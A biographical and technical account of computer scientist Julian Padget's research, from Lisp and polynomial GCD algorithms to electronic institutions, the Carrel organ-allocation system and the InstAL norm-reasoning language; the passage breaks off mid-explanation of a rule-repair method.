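# Julian Padget, computer scientist at the University of Bath

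## Education and early work on Lisp and computer algebra

Julian Padget is a computer scientist and a Reader, the rank below professor, in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Bath. From 1982 to the mid-1990s he published on computer algebra, which is exact computation with formulas rather than approximate numbers, and on Lisp, a family of programming languages dating from about 1960 in which programs and data have the same form. Since 1998 he has written mainly about societies of software agents and the rules that govern them. A software agent is a program that pursues goals on its own, often on behalf of a person or organisation. A norm is a rule about what an agent may, must or must not do, and the agent may be able to break it. An institution is a set of norms, together with rules that define what each action counts as and what follows from it.

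Padget received his doctorate from Bath in 1984. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Julian Alexander Padget* lists his adviser as John Fitch, who had built a Lisp system with Arthur Norman and worked on REDUCE, a computer algebra program that Anthony Hearn first designed in the late 1960s. The title of Padget's thesis, Padget (1984), *The preservation of the environment*, is a pun on the programming term for the record of what each name in a running program means. He had made the same pun a year earlier in a conference paper, Padget (1983), *The ecology of LISP*, subtitled "or the case for the preservation of the environment".

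### Formulas that swell

Lisp suited computer algebra because formulas vary in shape and length, and Lisp stores them as lists that can grow and shrink while the program runs. The main difficulty was that expressions could grow too large for memory partway through a calculation, even when the input was manageable and the answer was tiny. Specialists call this intermediate expression swell. For example, a program that multiplies x − 1 by x⁹⁹ + x⁹⁸ + … + x + 1 and writes out every product before collecting like terms has to hold 200 products, all but two of which cancel, leaving x¹⁰⁰ − 1.

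Padget's first listed paper, Padget (1982), *Escaping from intermediate expression swell*, used coroutines to tackle such swell in polynomial multiplication. A coroutine is a routine that can stop halfway, hand over a partial result and later resume from the same place. Multiplication can then release its terms a few at a time, so that terms which cancel meet early and the full list never has to be built. Ordinary functions cannot do this because they run to the end and their state is then discarded. Padget therefore described a dialect of Lisp that bases both calling and returning on what he called a closed continuation. A continuation is a record of what the program will do next. In this dialect, a coroutine is a more general kind of function.

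Swell is worse when a program computes the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which it must do whenever it reduces a fraction to lowest terms. Euclid's method of repeated division works, but the coefficients grow quickly. For example, dividing 7x³ + 2x + 5 by 5x² + 3x + 4, after multiplying through to avoid fractions, leaves a remainder of −27x + 209. The next division leaves 238,250, which shows only that the two polynomials have no factor in common.

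In *GCDHEU*, Char, Geddes and Gonnet (1984) proposed instead turning the polynomials into whole numbers, finding the greatest common divisor of those, and turning the result back into a polynomial. Suppose the inputs are (x + 1)(x + 2) and (x + 1)(x + 3), which the program receives only in expanded form, as x² + 3x + 2 and x² + 4x + 3. At x = 100 they equal 10302 and 10403. Their greatest common divisor is 101, which is 1 × 100 + 1 and so converts back to x + 1. The program then checks that x + 1 divides both inputs exactly.

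Reading back needs two refinements to work in general. Coefficients can be negative, so a digit larger than half the base stands for a negative number, and 99 reads back as x − 1. The program must also remove any extra numerical factor that the two values happen to share. If the second polynomial had been (x + 1)(x + 4), its value at 100 would have been 10504 and the common divisor 202, which reads back as 2x + 2, and the program would have had to divide out the 2.

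The method then depends on the number substituted for x. A large number produces long integers and slows the arithmetic, while a small one can give a wrong result that fails the division check. Padget and James Davenport, a specialist in computer algebra, studied this choice in *Heugcd: How elementary upperbounds generate cheaper data* (1985). Their program for REDUCE survives, and in its comments they describe it as an extension of the existing algorithm and explain how it picks its numbers.

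The first trial value, n, comes from an inequality that Cauchy published in 1829. If h is the largest coefficient of a polynomial, ignoring signs, and l is its leading coefficient, then every root lies within a distance 1 + h/l of zero. Davenport and Padget substitute n = 2 + 2(h/l), with h/l rounded up, so n is at least twice as far from zero as any root. Suppose the method has found a polynomial that divides both inputs but has missed a further common factor K. Every root of K is more than n/2 away from n, so the value of K at n is larger than n/2. But that value must divide the stray whole number stripped out at the end, which cannot exceed n/2 because none of the digits does. So no such K exists, and a candidate that passes the division check is the greatest common divisor. The argument needs the bound for only one of the two polynomials, so the program can use whichever gives the smaller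 n.

They also allowed x to be a fraction of the form 1/n. After clearing denominators, this amounts to reading the coefficients backwards, which helps when the last coefficient is larger than the first. For the pair above, the ratios are 3 and 4 reading forwards, and 3/2 and 4/3 reading backwards. The smallest is 4/3, which rounds up to 2 and gives n = 6. The values are then 1 + 3·6 + 2·36 = 91 and 1 + 4·6 + 3·36 = 133, which have two and three digits instead of five. Their greatest common divisor is 7, which is 1 × 6 + 1, or x + 1 again.

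If the first trial fails, the program chooses a second point using a modified form of Mignotte's inequality, which bounds the coefficients of a factor. It tries up to ten points in this phase and stops if none works. Before each full division, it runs a quick test by substituting x = 2 into both polynomials and checking whether one result divides the other.

The code handles polynomials in one variable only, and a comment in it describes its way of choosing the point as "not as general as it ought to be". The method never became the standard one in REDUCE. The manual, in *heugcd.tex*, offered it as an experimental switch, which had no effect if the user had also turned on a rival method. The idea had more success in Maple, a competing algebra system, which relied on the original version for ten years.

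### What a name means

The coroutines of 1982 required the names in a routine to mean the same thing when it resumed as when it stopped. Most Lisps of the time could not guarantee this. The difficulty had been known for years as the funarg ("functional argument") problem.

Suppose a function takes a number n and returns a new function that adds n to its argument. A programmer calls it with n = 3, keeps the result, and uses it later in a part of the program where n is 10. Most early Lisps used dynamic scoping, which looks up a name among the bindings in force when the name is used, so the new function would add 10, although the programmer almost certainly wanted it to add 3. One solution is to save the whole environment when the new function is created and keep it with the function. The environments then form a tree instead of a stack, and the system has to jump between branches.

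Lisp implementers had two ways of storing environments. Deep binding keeps a chain of names and values and searches it from the newest end. Switching to another environment is easy because the system starts from another chain, but every lookup may involve a long search. Shallow binding gives each name a single cell that holds its current value, so lookup is immediate, but switching environments means going through the cells and replacing their values.

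In *The ecology of LISP* Padget sought both advantages by labelling the nodes of the environment tree so that the labels would show whether one node was an ancestor of another. A value stored for a name applies only if its node is an ancestor of the program's current node. Checking the labels replaces the long search, and jumping to another branch does not require rewriting every cell. However, the system has to regenerate the labels from time to time, which Padget considered together with garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory.

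Padget and Fitch (1985), in *Closurize and Concentrate*, implemented the scheme in Cambridge Lisp and Portable Standard Lisp. They also implemented pure deep binding and full shallow binding in the same Cambridge Lisp, a sensible basis for comparison because any difference in speed would come from the binding method and not the rest of the system. They timed simple programs, whose environments behave like a stack, and programs that maintain several contexts at once. In the thesis, Padget reported that the new scheme compared favourably with the existing ones and gave programmers direct access to the environment, which let them build their own continuations and write algorithms that a stack had ruled out.

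Three years later, Padget was less enthusiastic about the problem. In his 1988 survey, *Three Uncommon Lisps*, he called it obscure and said it could be seen as one that Lisp had created for itself through dynamic scoping. Under the alternative, lexical scoping, the meaning of a name depends on where the function was written in the text. The compiler can therefore tell from the text which values a function must carry, and keep only those. Scheme, a small Lisp dialect, had shown in the mid-1970s how well this worked. In 1988, neither of the two systems that he and Fitch had used routinely supported functional arguments, so the labelling scheme had remained an experiment there, and the field was moving towards languages that hardly needed it.

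The survey is mainly about a different tension, between a Lisp that is easy to move to a new machine and a Lisp whose programs have a well-defined meaning. Portable Standard Lisp was an extreme example of the first kind. Its developers wanted REDUCE to run everywhere, and they wrote the Lisp system in Lisp itself, except for a very small number of C functions. The drawback was that mistakes could be hard to diagnose. Compiled code often skipped type checks, and the only sign of a mistake might be a protection violation from the machine.

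The designers of IBM's Lisp/VM began with a formal model of how the interpreter should behave, an extended version of the SECD machine that Peter Landin had devised for evaluating functional expressions. In many Lisps, a program could behave differently once compiled, because interpreters used dynamic scoping while compilers generally used lexical scoping, which was faster. When this happened in Lisp/VM, the implementers treated it as a compiler fault and fixed it, although macros, which rewrite a program before it runs, could still cause differences. But much of the system was written in assembler for the IBM 370, and Padget thought moving it to a different kind of computer was "almost unthinkable".

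Cambridge Lisp was the compromise. Fitch and Norman had written its core in BCPL, a forerunner of C, so anyone moving the system to another machine had to move BCPL first. Cambridge Lisp gave better traces for debugging than Portable Standard Lisp, but kept dynamic scoping as the default, which Padget considered a step backwards.

He offered no measurements in the survey and granted that usability is partly a matter of taste. He was also close to one of the three systems, Lisp/VM, having written *Experience With an Uncommon Lisp* (Alberga, Bosman-Clark et al., 1986) with four researchers at IBM. Still, he described its drawbacks as plainly as its merits. His general point, that some of the ideas Lisp users were just beginning to accept in 1988 were already more than ten years old, does not depend on which system one prefers.

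### EuLisp

By then Padget was helping to design a Lisp that might avoid the choice. In *Current Developments in LISP* (Padget, 1986), a survey of the field for a 1985 algebra conference, he had considered, among other things, how the design of each dialect affected symbolic algebra. In September 1985 a group of European researchers met at IRCAM, the music research institute in Paris, to discuss a new dialect. In a 1994 foreword written for the EuLisp group, Padget and Harry Bretthauer described the aim as a language less constrained by the past than Common Lisp, the large American dialect that was becoming the norm, and less minimalist than Scheme.

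The group presented its ideas at two conferences in 1986, one on artificial intelligence in Brighton and one on Lisp in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Lisp conference paper, *Desiderata for the standardisation of LISP* (Padget, Chailloux and colleagues, 1986), set out how Lisp might become a national and international standard. Its fourteen authors acknowledged how much they had learned from Common Lisp. They proposed defining Lisp in layers, so that an implementer could provide a small language first and add the rest on top.

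*An overview of EuLisp* (Padget, Nuyens and Bretthauer, 1993) describes a language with two layers. Level 0 contains the working language, and Level 1 adds features such as metaclasses, which are classes whose members are classes. Metaclasses let a programmer change how the object system behaves.

Modules and classes are the language's building blocks. A module is a collection of definitions that exports only what the programmer specifies and imports nothing automatically, so a module with no import list lacks even the basic operators. The programmer can import another module whole, exclude or select particular names, or rename them. If two different definitions are imported under the same name, the system reports an error before the program runs. Imports needed at run time are listed separately from those needed to expand macros. One awkward limit was that two modules could not refer to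 each other, since each had to exist before the other could use it.

Older Lisps had built-in types, such as numbers and strings, and a separate object system added later. EuLisp instead puts everything in a single hierarchy of classes, or kinds of object, so a number belongs to a class in the same sense as anything the user defines. The third distinguishing feature is threads, which are several lines of execution within one program, with locks to stop them from corrupting shared data.

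EuLisp's design also settled the argument about names by using lexical scoping and confining dynamic bindings to special forms that mark them clearly. The language has continuations, but a program can use each one only once, and only while the code that created it is still running. They are far more limited than those in the 1984 thesis, and more limited than Scheme's.

EuLisp did not displace Common Lisp, and the history of the project suggests why. Padget and Bretthauer admitted that progress had come in bursts, when someone had the time and energy to develop part of the language. The European Commission paid for meetings from 1987, but serious drafting of the definition began only in 1989, when the French institute INRIA supported nine months of work. The Software Preservation Group's *Documentation* page lists version 0.7.5 of the definition in June 1991, 0.95 in September 1992 and 0.99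 in August 1993. Common Lisp had a definition before the group met, and became an American national standard in 1994. EuLisp had a cleaner design, but it arrived late and without a large company behind it, so it had little to offer people who already had working programs. It influenced Dylan, a language from Apple, and ISLISP, the dialect that became an international standard.

### Parallel Lisp

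Padget developed threads further than any other part of EuLisp. Researchers at Bath were already interested in running Lisp on several processors, and Fitch had presented a design for a concurrent Lisp machine at the 1983 conference where Padget gave his ecology paper. DBLP's list of his publications, *Julian A. Padget*, shows concurrency becoming his main subject from 1991, starting with a paper on concurrent object-oriented programming written with Fitch and their colleague Russell Bradford. In 1993 Padget, Neil Berrington, Peter Broadbery and David De Roure described EuLisp's threads as "a concurrency toolbox", a fair name for a design that gave programmers basic parts for building their own style of parallelism.

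The same year, Simon Merrall and Padget extended EuLisp for SIMD machines, in which many processors carry out the same instruction in step, each on its own data. Threads are of little use there because the processors cannot carry out different instructions at the same time. The programmer instead needs a kind of value that is spread over all the processors and that a single operation can transform at once.

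Padget then worked with Duncan Batey on systems that combined different kinds of machines. A program written for one type of parallel computer usually ran badly on another, or failed to run at all. Two of their papers, from 1992 and 1995, have "coordination" in the title, meaning getting separate computations to work together without tying the program to particular hardware. DBLP lists a 1995 progress report on a "virtual multicomputer" and then nothing until 1998, when Padget and Bradford published a model of a Spanish fish market in which the parts to be coordinated were buyers and sellers.

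## From programming languages to markets and institutions of software agents

In *Agent Mediated Auctions*, Noriega took the fish market, a wholesale auction where Spanish boats sell their catch, as a metaphor for trade between programs. He and his colleagues in Barcelona turned it into working software. Cortés, another Barcelona researcher, distinguished Fishmarket, the formal model, from FM96.5, one program that implemented it. Padget had turned to this work by 1997, when he wrote the paper on FM96.5, an auction house in Java, with Juan Antonio Rodríguez, Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra. In *Foundations of Multi-Agent Systems*, Luck, d'Inverno and Fisher also named Padget and Bradford among the contributors to a 1997 workshop on the subject.

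Padget and Bradford had spent 18 months helping to build simulations of the market before they wrote their model. They said they wrote the paper because a more precise description was due. A European project called VIM, apparently short for the "virtual multicomputer" of Padget's 1995 report, paid part of the cost, so the new work seems to have begun as part of the earlier work.

### A fish auction as messages

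In a downward-bidding auction, the auctioneer starts at a high price and lowers it until a buyer bids, who then gets the fish at that price. If two buyers bid at the same price, they have collided, and the auctioneer restarts from a somewhat higher price. If the price reaches the seller's minimum, the auctioneer withdraws the lot.

Padget and Bradford described the participants in the pi-calculus, a mathematical notation for processes that communicate over channels and can send each other the channels themselves. A simplified version of one call to one buyer looks like this on the auctioneer's side:

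(νr) b⟨27, r⟩ . r(x)

The auctioneer creates a new channel r, sends the price 27 and r along the buyer's channel b, and waits on r for an answer x. The buyer's process, b(p, r) . r⟨yes⟩, receives a price and a channel, then sends "yes" back along that channel.

Suppose buyers A, B and C want a crate of hake. The auctioneer sends all three the price 30, then 29, then 28, and all three refuse each time. At 27, A and B both accept, so the auctioneer announces a collision and restarts at 29, which everyone refuses. At 28, A would rather pay one more than risk another tie, so A alone accepts and gets the crate. Each call comes with a new reply channel, so the auctioneer cannot mistake a late answer to an earlier call for an answer to the current one.

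In the auction hall, everyone hears the same voice and silence counts as a refusal. The pi-calculus has no clock and its processes can run at any speed, so "nobody has bid" and "two buyers bid at once" both have to be defined in terms of messages. In the version above, every buyer must answer every call, and two bids collide if they answer the same call, whichever arrives first. This is fair to buyers with slow connections, but a single buyer whose program has crashed holds up the whole sale. A time limit would solve that problem, but it would be unfair to buyers with slow connections.

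Much of this was familiar to Padget, who had designed threads for EuLisp. A reply channel works much like a continuation, since it determines where the result goes next, and the paper's references still included Leslie Valiant's model of parallel computation. Padget and Bradford called the result an educational exercise, meant partly to teach themselves the notation, and left the correctness and completeness of the model for later.

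### Auctions without an auctioneer

In an electronic auction modelled on an auction hall, trading stops if the auctioneer's program fails. In 1999 Padget and Marc Esteva, a Barcelona researcher, argued that electronic institutions need not follow the structure of their physical counterparts, and they removed the auctioneer.

Esteva and Padget instead had interagents, programs that connect trading agents with the market, compare the bids using an adapted form of leader election, a standard method from distributed computing. In a common textbook version, the processes form a ring and each sends its own number to its neighbour. A process passes on any number larger than its own and discards any smaller one. Only the largest number gets all the way round, so the process that receives its own number back is elected leader.

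The same procedure finds the highest bidder if agents send bids instead of identity numbers. Suppose A bids 40, B bids 55 and C bids 48, and each sends its bid to the next in the ring, with C sending to A. B discards A's 40. A passes on C's 48, which is higher than its own bid, but B discards that too. B's 55 passes through C and A and returns to B, so B wins. Unlike identity numbers, bids can be equal, so the auction also needs a rule for ties. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the messages must also bring back that bid.

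Esteva and Padget separated a general auction scheme from the parts that differ between auctions, and specified those parts for first-price, second-price, Dutch (descending-price) and English (ascending-price) auctions. They built a prototype of the bid comparison in Pict, a programming language based on the pi-calculus, and planned to add it to the Fishmarket software.

The more resilient design requires more trust. Basic leader election assumes that every process follows the procedure, but a bidder with money at stake has a motive to discard a rival's higher number. The scheme is safer if the market supplies the interagents and bidders cannot alter them, but the market then keeps its authority, spread across many programs instead of one. Padget returned to the subject with Gradwell, Oey and colleagues in *Engineering Large-scale Distributed Auctions* (2008), this time using simulation.

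### A language for institutions

The auction room was only one part of the fish market. Sellers also had to register their goods and buyers had to settle their bills, and the rules set out how events in one place affected what could happen in another. Cortés called such an arrangement an institution in the sense of the economist Douglass North, a set of "artificial constraints that articulate agent interactions".

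In their 2001 paper *Formalizing a Language for Institutions and Norms*, Esteva, Padget and Sierra designed ISLANDER, a language for writing down these constraints. An agent's role, such as buyer or auctioneer, determines which scenes it may enter and what it may do there. A scene is a structured conversation, which the designer draws as a graph. The nodes are stages, and each arc is a message that moves the conversation from one stage to the next. The graph also marks where agents in each role may join or leave.

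A second graph connects the scenes and shows which roles may move along which path. In the fish market, a buyer might go from admission to the auction and then to settlement, but could not leave with the fish straight from the auction. Norms oblige an agent that has sent certain messages in one scene to send others elsewhere, so a buyer who has won a lot must pay for it in the settlement scene.

*Extending CARREL's Architecture for Agents to Argue*, by Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, includes examples of ISLANDER code that look a good deal like Lisp, with nested lists and definitions that open with words such as "define-scene". The language also has rules for what a name means, an old question of Padget's. A question mark before a name means that the current message gives it a value, and an exclamation mark means that it keeps the value it already has. When an agent asks a room's manager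 for admission, the request gives values to the names for both, so a refusal has to come from that manager and go to that agent. The resemblance to Lisp need not have come from Bath, though, since Cortés listed Lisp-like languages among his main research topics.

### Carrel

The most ambitious use of the language was Carrel, an electronic institution for distributing human tissue and organs. Padget worked on it with Javier Vázquez-Salceda and Ulises Cortés of the Technical University of Catalonia, and with Antonio López-Navidad and Francisco Caballero, who worked on transplants at the Hospital de la Santa Creu i Sant Pau in Barcelona. Transplants had become more successful, demand had grown, and transplant coordinators were struggling with the volume of requests.

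Carrel's outside agents represent hospitals and tissue banks, and the patient appears only as data. Cortés, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues described the hospital's side in *UCTx*, using cornea transplants as their example. A surgeon enters a request, and one agent checks that it is complete. A coordinating agent then checks it against the hospital's protocols and creates a "finder" agent to look for that one piece of tissue. The finder carries a sealed electronic envelope containing the urgency of the case, the hospital's signed identification, the details of the tissue and the recipient, and a selection function. The selection function is a formula for scoring the available pieces that combines the surgeon's medical preferences with the hospital's concerns, such as cost.

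The finder shows its certificate in Carrel's reception room, then asks in the exchange room what is available. According to Tolchinsky and colleagues, the room's manager replies with a list of suitable pieces, the finder returns the list with a weight on each, and the manager makes a provisional assignment. Two finders may want the same piece, which the designers, like the fish traders, called a collision. The weights help resolve collisions in Carrel, whereas the fish market used price. Suppose one hospital gives cornea X a weight of 0.9 and cornea Y 0.8, while another gives X 0.7 and Y 0.2. Both prefer X, but giving X to the second hospital and Y to the first yields a total weight of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the reverse.

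The finder then goes to a confirmation room, where it can accept or refuse. If it accepts and no higher-priority request arrives within a set time, the manager confirms the assignment and issues a delivery plan. Otherwise the manager withdraws the piece and the finder may negotiate again. If no suitable piece was available, the finder gives its reason for leaving, and Carrel logs it for the authorities to inspect.

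A tissue bank can store corneas until someone asks for them, but a donated heart needs a recipient at once, so the search starts with the organ rather than the patient. The hospital's agent offers the organ, and Carrel calls in agents for patients on the waiting lists. In *Integrating the organ and tissue allocation processes through an agent-mediated electronic institution* (2002), Vázquez-Salceda, Cortés and Padget combined both procedures in one design and proposed a first way of linking Carrel platforms in different places. Vázquez-Salceda, Cortés and colleagues developed the organ procedure in *The organ allocation process* (2003).

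The norms for hospitals that join Carrel require them to make all organ offers and tissue requests through it, accept its assignments, and report what later happens to the organ or tissue. Other norms govern Carrel's own agents. In *Formalizing an electronic institution for the distribution of human tissues*, Vázquez-Salceda, Padget and colleagues (2003) made each agent's access to patient records depend on its role.

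They also treated the specification as a blueprint for code. A program can read the graph of a scene and generate a skeleton for each agent, with the stages and messages in place and gaps where a programmer adds the decisions. This is close to what a compiler does, and Padget's background in languages probably mattered most here. He had worked with Oliver Vickers in 2002 on ready-made components for such skeletons, and *Towards HARMONIA*, a 2003 paper with Daniel Jiménez Pastor, aimed to generate whole electronic organisations automatically. In *The Role of Norms and Electronic Institutions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda (2004) used the name HarmonIA for a broader framework that leads from abstract norms to procedures that software can follow.

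Carrel does not seem to have reached hospitals in these years. *CARREL* (2006), a short report for transplant specialists, described a fully developed prototype with working matching and allocation, which health authorities still had to test and validate. At the time, coordinators were sending donor data by telephone and fax, one organ at a time. The published design is good evidence that the rules of a real institution can be written in this form, but it provides no evidence about whether patients would have received organs sooner.

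### Preventing or penalising

Any designer of an electronic institution such as Carrel has to decide whether the software should make a forbidden act impossible (regimentation) or leave it possible, detect it and impose a penalty (enforcement). Scenes in ISLANDER mainly use regimentation. An agent cannot validly send a message if the graph has no arc for it at the current stage.

For much of what Carrel does, preventing violations is plainly better than punishing them. Strangers may have written the agents, and nobody can undo the harm if an agent reads a patient's record it shouldn't see or a heart goes to the wrong hospital. Prevention also saves the institution the work of catching offenders. A fine makes more sense in the fish market, where a buyer who bids beyond their credit wastes only a little time, which money can make up for.

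But prevention works only on acts that pass through the software. Carrel can ensure that only one hospital receives the delivery plan for a cornea, but it cannot stop a coordinator from arranging a transfer privately by phone or force a hospital to report honestly on how a patient fared. Norms governing such acts need penalties, and a good penalty is hard to find. Refusing the hospital's next request, for example, would punish a patient who had done nothing wrong.

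The other argument for penalties is that designers do not foresee everything. When following a rule would be disastrous, an agent can break it and answer for it afterwards, whereas it would be stuck if the action it needed had no arc. However, an agent that can bear the penalty may break the rule whenever it expects to gain by doing so.

In the version of Carrel that Tolchinsky and colleagues described, an institution manager records every event, as Spanish data protection law required, and acts as a "guardian agent" that intervenes only when the system is about to enter an unsafe state, such as a breach of the national rules on allocation. The log would also let an authority establish afterwards who had broken which rule. A graph of permitted moves is little help with that because it does not represent violations. To reason about a violation, a program needs a description of both what the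 agent did and what it should have done.

### Workshops, diagrams and mathematical services

Padget also edited several volumes in this new field. DBLP lists him as sole editor of *Collaboration between Human and Artificial Societies* (1999), and as one of five editors of the papers from a 2002 workshop in Bologna on electronic commerce between agents. He was one of eight editors of the first volume in the COIN (coordination, organisations, institutions and norms) series, which combined papers from two workshops held in Utrecht in July 2005, one on norms and institutions and the other on organisations. He also co-edited the third volume, from meetings in Honolulu and Durham in 2007.

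Padget also continued to pursue his older interests. From 2001 to 2005 he and Vitus Lam applied the pi-calculus to UML, the standard set of diagrams for software design. One kind of UML diagram shows the states an object can be in, and another shows the messages that objects exchange. Designers draw them separately, so the two can contradict each other. For example, one diagram may show a customer paying before the order exists, while the other rules this out. Lam and Padget translated both into the pi-calculus, where a program can check whether they agree.

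Padget also returned to computer algebra. In 2004 he, Davenport, Olga Caprotti and Mike Dewar published *Mathematics on the (Semantic) Net*, and over the next three years he wrote a series of papers, mostly with William Naylor, Simone Ludwig and Omer Rana, on finding mathematical services on the web. A user with an equation to solve may describe the problem differently from a service that can solve it. For example, a search for matching words would not connect a request for the solutions of x² = 4 with a service advertised as finding the roots of polynomials. The matchmaking program has to do some algebra to recognise that x² = 4 and x² − 4 = 0 are the same problem.

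## Work with Marina De Vos and Owen Cliffe on reasoning about norms

In 2005 Padget began publishing on the logic of norms and violations with two Bath colleagues, Marina De Vos and Owen Cliffe. De Vos worked on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. DBLP lists her as first author of a 2005 paper, with Padget and Cliffe among the co-authors, on a platform for agents that reason using logic programs. Cliffe was a doctoral student of both Padget and De Vos. The Mathematics Genealogy Project dates his doctorate to 2006, but Bath's record of the thesis, Cliffe (2007), *Specifying and Analysing Institutions in Multi-agent Systems Using Answer Set Programming*, gives 1 January 2007. As far as the publications show, Padget brought eight years of work on electronic institutions, De Vos brought the logic programming, and Cliffe's thesis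 contains the first full description of InstAL, the language that came out of the collaboration.

Cliffe, De Vos and Padget turned to logic because testing a few runs of an institution proves little. In *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions* (2007), they argued that institutions would be really useful only once designers could prove what does or does not hold in every possible encounter between agents.

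### Events, facts and violations

In *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, Cliffe, De Vos and Padget defined an institution as five components, ⟨E, F, C, G, Δ⟩. E is the set of events. Some are observable, such as shooting somebody, and others, such as murder, exist only because a society's rules define them. F is the set of fluents, which are facts that stay true until some event ends them. C specifies which fluents each event starts or ends. G specifies which events count as which others, an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Δ is the set of fluents that are true at the start. C and G can both depend on the current state, so a wedding ceremony may count as a marriage only if the couple have a licence.

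Some of the facts in F describe the particular setting, such as who owns what. The others are permissions, powers and obligations, which every institution has. An institutional event has no effect without power, but one that has power and lacks permission takes effect and is a violation. For example, a couple are not married if the person conducting the wedding has no power to marry people, but if that person has the power and lacks only permission, the couple are married and the celebrant has broken a rule. A designer can therefore decide for each act whether to prevent it by withholding the power or make it punishable by withholding permission.

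An obligation has the form obl(e, d, v), which means that event e must happen before event d, or else v, usually a violation, happens. The deadline d is an event rather than a clock time.

Each update starts from one observable event. The program first collects all the institutional events that it generates, directly or through a chain, as long as they have power and their conditions hold. It then adds a violation for each event that lacked permission and for each obligation whose deadline has arrived. A violation can count as a further event, so the program repeats these steps until nothing new appears. Finally, it works out the set I of facts that all these events start and the set T of facts that they end. If S is the old state, the new one is

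S′ = (S − T) ∪ I

Everything that no event touches carries over. If one update both ends and starts the same fact, the fact holds afterwards.

Cliffe and colleagues used a loan as their example. When Bob borrows money, the new state records that he has a loan and the obligation obl(payback, leave, nonpay), which requires him to repay before he leaves. If Bob's next message is that he is leaving, it generates the institutional event "leave". This is the deadline and Bob has not paid, so the program adds the violation "nonpay". Leaving also ends Bob's power to repay. The loan remains in the new state, and no event in the institution can now remove it.

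### From rules to possible histories

To compute with this model, the three translated it into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver returns every consistent set of conclusions. A typical rule has the form a ← b, not c, which means that a follows if b holds and the program has no grounds for c. In slightly simplified form, the rule for acts without permission is

viol(e, t) ← occurred(e, t), not perm(e, t)

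This rule belongs to a part of the program that also makes facts persist and is the same for every institution. Another part ensures that exactly one observable event happens at each step, and the rest describes the particular institution.

If the designer supplies the whole sequence of events, there is exactly one answer set, which records the state after each step. Corapi, Russo and colleagues noted in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (2011) that the computation required is proportional to the number of steps. If the designer leaves the events open, the solver fills them in every way it can, and each answer set is one possible history. To check whether a bad outcome is reachable, the designer adds a condition that excludes all histories without that outcome. Each remaining answer set shows one way the outcome could occur.

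In the loan example, Cliffe and colleagues asked the solver for histories in which somebody borrows and never repays. With Bob as the only agent, it returned one history of two events, in which Bob borrows and then leaves. They then added a second institution to enforce contracts. Under its rules, non-payment is a breach that creates an obligation to penalise the borrower before the contract ends, and a fine counts as repayment in the original institution. The same query then returned no histories. This is a useful check that the two sets of rules fit together, but it is not evidence that a real lender would get the money, because the fine settles the debt by definition.

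The user must also tell the solver in advance how many steps to consider, so an empty result proves only that the bad outcome cannot happen within that number of steps. Longer searches soon require much more computation, because four possible events at each step give 256 histories of four steps and over a million of ten. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, acknowledged that the number of answer sets is exponential in the worst case. They advised writing queries that restrict the solver to histories of interest. They also built a program that draws the results, since even a single answer set can be hard to read.

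### InstAL

Few designers want to write answer set programs by hand, and those who try make mistakes. InstAL lets them write statements closer to English, such as "borrow(A) initiates loan(A)" or "msg_borrow(A) generates borrow(A)", where A stands for any agent. A translator expands each statement into rules for all the agents and adds the general rules about persistence and violations.

At first this helped designers only with writing the institution. To ask a question about it, they still had to know how the translation represented events and facts. Hopton's Bath undergraduate dissertation, *Modelling Institutions using Answer Set Programming* (2009), added a query language, InstQL, and an editor that brought the separate tools together.

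Padget and colleagues give a longer example, in which firms bid for building contracts. They split the process into four institutions, for publication, review, decision and notification, and connect them through a "bridge" institution. When submissions close in the first institution, for example, the bridge generates the event that starts the review in the next. One institution can affect another only if it has the power to do so. Designers can test each institution alone before joining them, much as programmers test the modules of a large program.

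InstAL can also run alongside a live system. It receives each event as it happens, computes the next state, and passes any new obligations to the agents, which can then decide whether to comply. An agent can also use it to check whether a planned action would break a rule. Padget and colleagues listed applications including characters in the virtual world Second Life, vehicles in a traffic simulation, phones that share connections to relieve a network, and laws that conflict between jurisdictions. These were simulations, virtual worlds or models of rules, so they show that the language can express many kinds of norm, but not how well it works for an organisation that depends on it. Padget, Cliffe and De Vos also took part in ALIVE, a European project that applied norms and models of organisations to the coordination of web services.

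InstAL has no clock, so a designer cannot say that a bid is due within a week. The designer has to define an event that marks the end of the week and rely on another program to report it. Padget and colleagues acknowledged that this is frustrating at first, but thought it improved the models by making designers identify the events that matter. They were more concerned that writing a specification takes substantial knowledge of logic and that people are poor at foreseeing how large sets of rules will interact. They suggested that software might one day draft a first version from the text of a policy.

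A harder limit is that the program can use only the events reported to it. If a report is false or missing, all the later permissions and violations may be wrong, even if the logic is sound. For instance, if coordinators arranged a transfer by phone outside Carrel, the program would receive no event. Padget and colleagues also meant the framework only to observe events and keep the state up to date, so they left participants to deal with any violation.

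### Repairing rules from examples

A query can show that the rules are wrong but may not show which one to change. In 2011 De Vos and Padget published a method for proposing repairs. Their co-authors were Domenico Corapi and Alessandra Russo of Imperial College London and Ken Satoh of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. They tried the method on a small file-sharing institution.

Alice, Bob and Charlie hold different blocks of a file and want the rest. After downloading a block, an agent must share one before downloading again. Charlie, a VIP, is exempt. A download that breaks the rule counts as misuse and ends the agent's power to download.

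| Step | Event | Alice may download | Bob may download | Charlie may download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Alice downloads x3 from Bob | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Charlie downloads x3 from Bob | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Bob downloads x1 from Alice | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Charlie downloads x1 from Alice | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Alice downloads x5 from Charlie | No | No | Yes |
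| 6 | Alice downloads x4 from Bob | No | Yes | Yes |

Alice regains permission at step 3 because Bob's download makes her share a block. Charlie has shared nothing between steps 2 and 4, and only the exemption prevents a violation. At step 6, Alice has the power to download but not the permission, so she gets x4 and commits a violation. The violation counts as misuse and ends her power. If she shares a block later, she will regain permission, but her downloads will no longer have any effect.

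The researchers' initial rules had three faults. A wrong variable name meant that a download counted only if an agent downloaded from itself, the exemption for VIPs was missing, and no rule defined misuse. The designer supplied six downloads and the intended outcome of each, with a violation only at step 6.

The method turns the repair into an answer set problem. It gives each condition a switch that lets the solver delete that condition, and gives each rule a place for an exception. The solver then searches for the smallest set of deletions, additions and new rules that produces the intended outcomes.

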